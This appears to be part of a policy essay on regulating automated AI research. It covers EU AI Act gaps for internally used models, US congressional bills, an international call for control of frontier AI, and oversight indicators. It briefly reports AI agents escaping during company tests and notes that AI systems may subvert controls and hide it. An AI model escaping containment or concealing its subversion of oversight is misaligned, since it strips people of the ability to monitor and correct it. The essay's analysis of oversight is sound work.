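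The EU's AI Act covers companies that put an AI system into service for their own use. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think this exemption should protect a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial research. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, refer only to placing a model on the market, which leaves a gap for models used internally. An explanatory passage in the Act closes much of this gap by treating a model as marketed once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, though no court has tested this interpretation.

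Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. They must update their assessment when, for example, a model gains new tools or much more computing power. This suits a changing system better than a quarterly deadline, but the companies judge which changes matter. If a company uses a system only internally, officials mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety process and reports of serious incidents. The company must submit the detailed reports on a model's abilities only when it puts the model on the market.

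European regulators can impose stronger penalties than the American states can. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", August 2026). The threat of losing European customers gives the Commission influence over American companies, but it wouldn't directly stop a company in California from continuing its research there.

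The Commission's response to that summer's escapes shows how slowly these powers work. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, more than four months after OpenAI's agents had escaped. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents got out, as The Next Web reported in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could regulate the finished product but not the research stage, where an intelligence explosion would happen.

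### The proposals in Congress

The US government can act quickly without new legislation. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it limited the first version to a small group of partners at the government's request. But the company's own researchers can still use a model during a limited launch. Informal requests also follow no published standard, and a company with powerful friends may be able to refuse them.

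As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, described in Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet". Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This would give the government a veto over products, but its effect on an intelligence explosion would depend on whether "release" included use inside the company. Kwon and Casper found that a federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban unapproved deployment but defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the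 company. A developer could therefore run an automated research laboratory for years without triggering the ban.

Of the three, Transformer describes only the SAFE AI Act as letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This is close to the speed limit that Chan and colleagues suggest. The act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so that officials wouldn't have to rely on quarterly summaries. It would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, which would give them a financial reason to be careful even where the regulator had set no rule.

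Most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, effective compute would grow roughly 30-fold in that time. If Congress passed the Act on the day the faster explosion in the growth model began, the regulator would get most of its powers about when software had improved a thousandfold. The delay is reasonable for an agency that has to hire experts and write rules, but it means the Act would be useful mainly if Congress passed it well before an explosion.

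None of the three proposals was law in early December, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its session ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them. The proposals would also need the signature of a president who opposes "robust regulation", or enough votes to override a veto.

### The leaders' call for control

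Governments that don't host the leading companies have begun to ask for a say. On September 21, 2026, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. When the Dutch government published the statement the next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21.

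The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

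The last request comes closest to what steering would require, because it links a measured capability to a meeting at which governments could respond. But the leaders didn't name a threshold or say what states should do once they met. The first request also leaves open whether "deployment" includes internal use. If internal use doesn't count, a company could automate its research without running the proposed tests.

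The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India didn't sign at the launch. The signatories therefore had no direct authority over the main American and Chinese developers, though some of them control things those developers need. The Netherlands, for example, could restrict exports of the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. But this would mostly affect chips made years later, and would do little about an intelligence explosion that runs on chips companies already own.

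Other leaders could still endorse the statement. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, separately said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The G20 is a more useful forum than a meeting of the signatories alone because the countries with the most compute would be present. Even a successful negotiation would take time. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, more than three and a half years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it, and then had to develop its inspection system.

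### What a regulator would need to measure

Any of these bodies would need better information than current laws provide. Tests of what a model can do are a poor guide to how much research a company has automated, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking the research process itself. The table gives some useful indicators from that paper and related work, and how each could mislead.

| Indicator | What a change could reveal | How it could mislead |
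|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes to capital, such as compute, rather than staff | Machines are taking over research work | Chip prices or salaries may have changed |
| How researchers divide their time | People are moving from doing research to supervising it | Staff may approve work they don't understand |
| Incidents in which AI systems subvert controls | Oversight is failing | The number may fall because systems have become better at hiding |
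| Serious defects, and the time staff take to find them | People are losing track of what the systems do | The figures arrive after the damage |
| Pace of gains in efficiency and capability | Progress is accelerating | Extra compute may be the cause |

The indicators are more informative together. Suppose that over six months a company's spending on compute rises from 70 to 85 percent of its research budget, and its staff go from taking three days to find a serious defect to taking twelve. The rise in spending alone might only mean that chips had become more expensive. Together, the two changes suggest that AI is doing more of the work and people are checking it less well. If progress has also sped up, the regulator has good reason to send in auditors before the next training run.

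Chan and colleagues propose that companies also report how they decide to use an automated research system more widely, and where AI influences their most important research choices. Governments could also require independent evaluators to test such systems before a company uses them internally. A regulator could then learn about a risky change before it leads to more defects.

The hardest problem is deciding how much automation is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measurements of their automation, but neither has proposed levels that would trigger limits. Nobody has enough experience to choose the right numbers yet. A regulator could start with a low threshold for closer inspection, where a mistake does little harm, and a higher one for restrictions. It could adjust both as it learned which changes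 came before failures.

### The dangers of a strong regulator

A regulator that could slow automated research might end up serving the companies it regulates. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it can happen without bribery. The US aviation regulator, for example, let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because those employees had the expertise. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator could become even more dependent, since companies have the data and most of the specialists, and officials may need the companies' own AI systems to analyse what the companies report.

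Capture can also make rules too strict in the wrong places. A large company can afford hundreds of compliance staff, and may welcome a licensing requirement that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Chan and colleagues would reduce this problem by reserving the heaviest duties for companies whose systems are at the frontier of automated research or exceed a set level of ability. A university laboratory or a new firm with modest models would then avoid most of the compliance costs.

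Anthropic's policy is a useful model for keeping reviewers independent. Its outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on working for AI companies. They can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic still chooses them, with the trust's approval. A government could go further by assigning auditors itself and paying them from an industry levy, so that a company couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work. It could also make officials wait before taking jobs at companies they had supervised.

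The risk that a government would slow every company except a favoured one is particularly serious with the three proposals in Congress, because the president can fire the head of the Commerce Department at will. A president could have the regulator approve one company's training runs quickly and keep asking its competitors for more evidence. If automated research were accelerating, a two-month delay might decide which company led the industry. Government evaluators inside the companies could also pass one firm's methods to another.

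Common tests for all companies would protect better against abuse if the regulator also had to give written reasons and a court could review a refusal within days. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments buy AI tools to strengthen the checks between their own branches. For example, a congressional committee could use one to search thousands of licensing decisions for signs of favouritism. Courts and committees would need to see confidential evidence, which would make a leak more likely. A president can use informal requests selectively too, so the danger of abuse isn't a good reason to rely on them alone.

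AI can also change faster than the rules. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As training methods improve, companies will be able to build equally capable models below that threshold. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the updates take effect only if legislators pass them.

Legislators could avoid some of this delay by deciding on the response in advance and making the first step automatic. A company whose indicators crossed a set level would have to stop expanding its automated research for two weeks while officials examined the evidence. The pause would end unless the regulator gave reasons to extend it. False alarms would cause some of these pauses, but OpenAI's own two-week pause in the summer of 2026 suggests that a leading company can withstand one.
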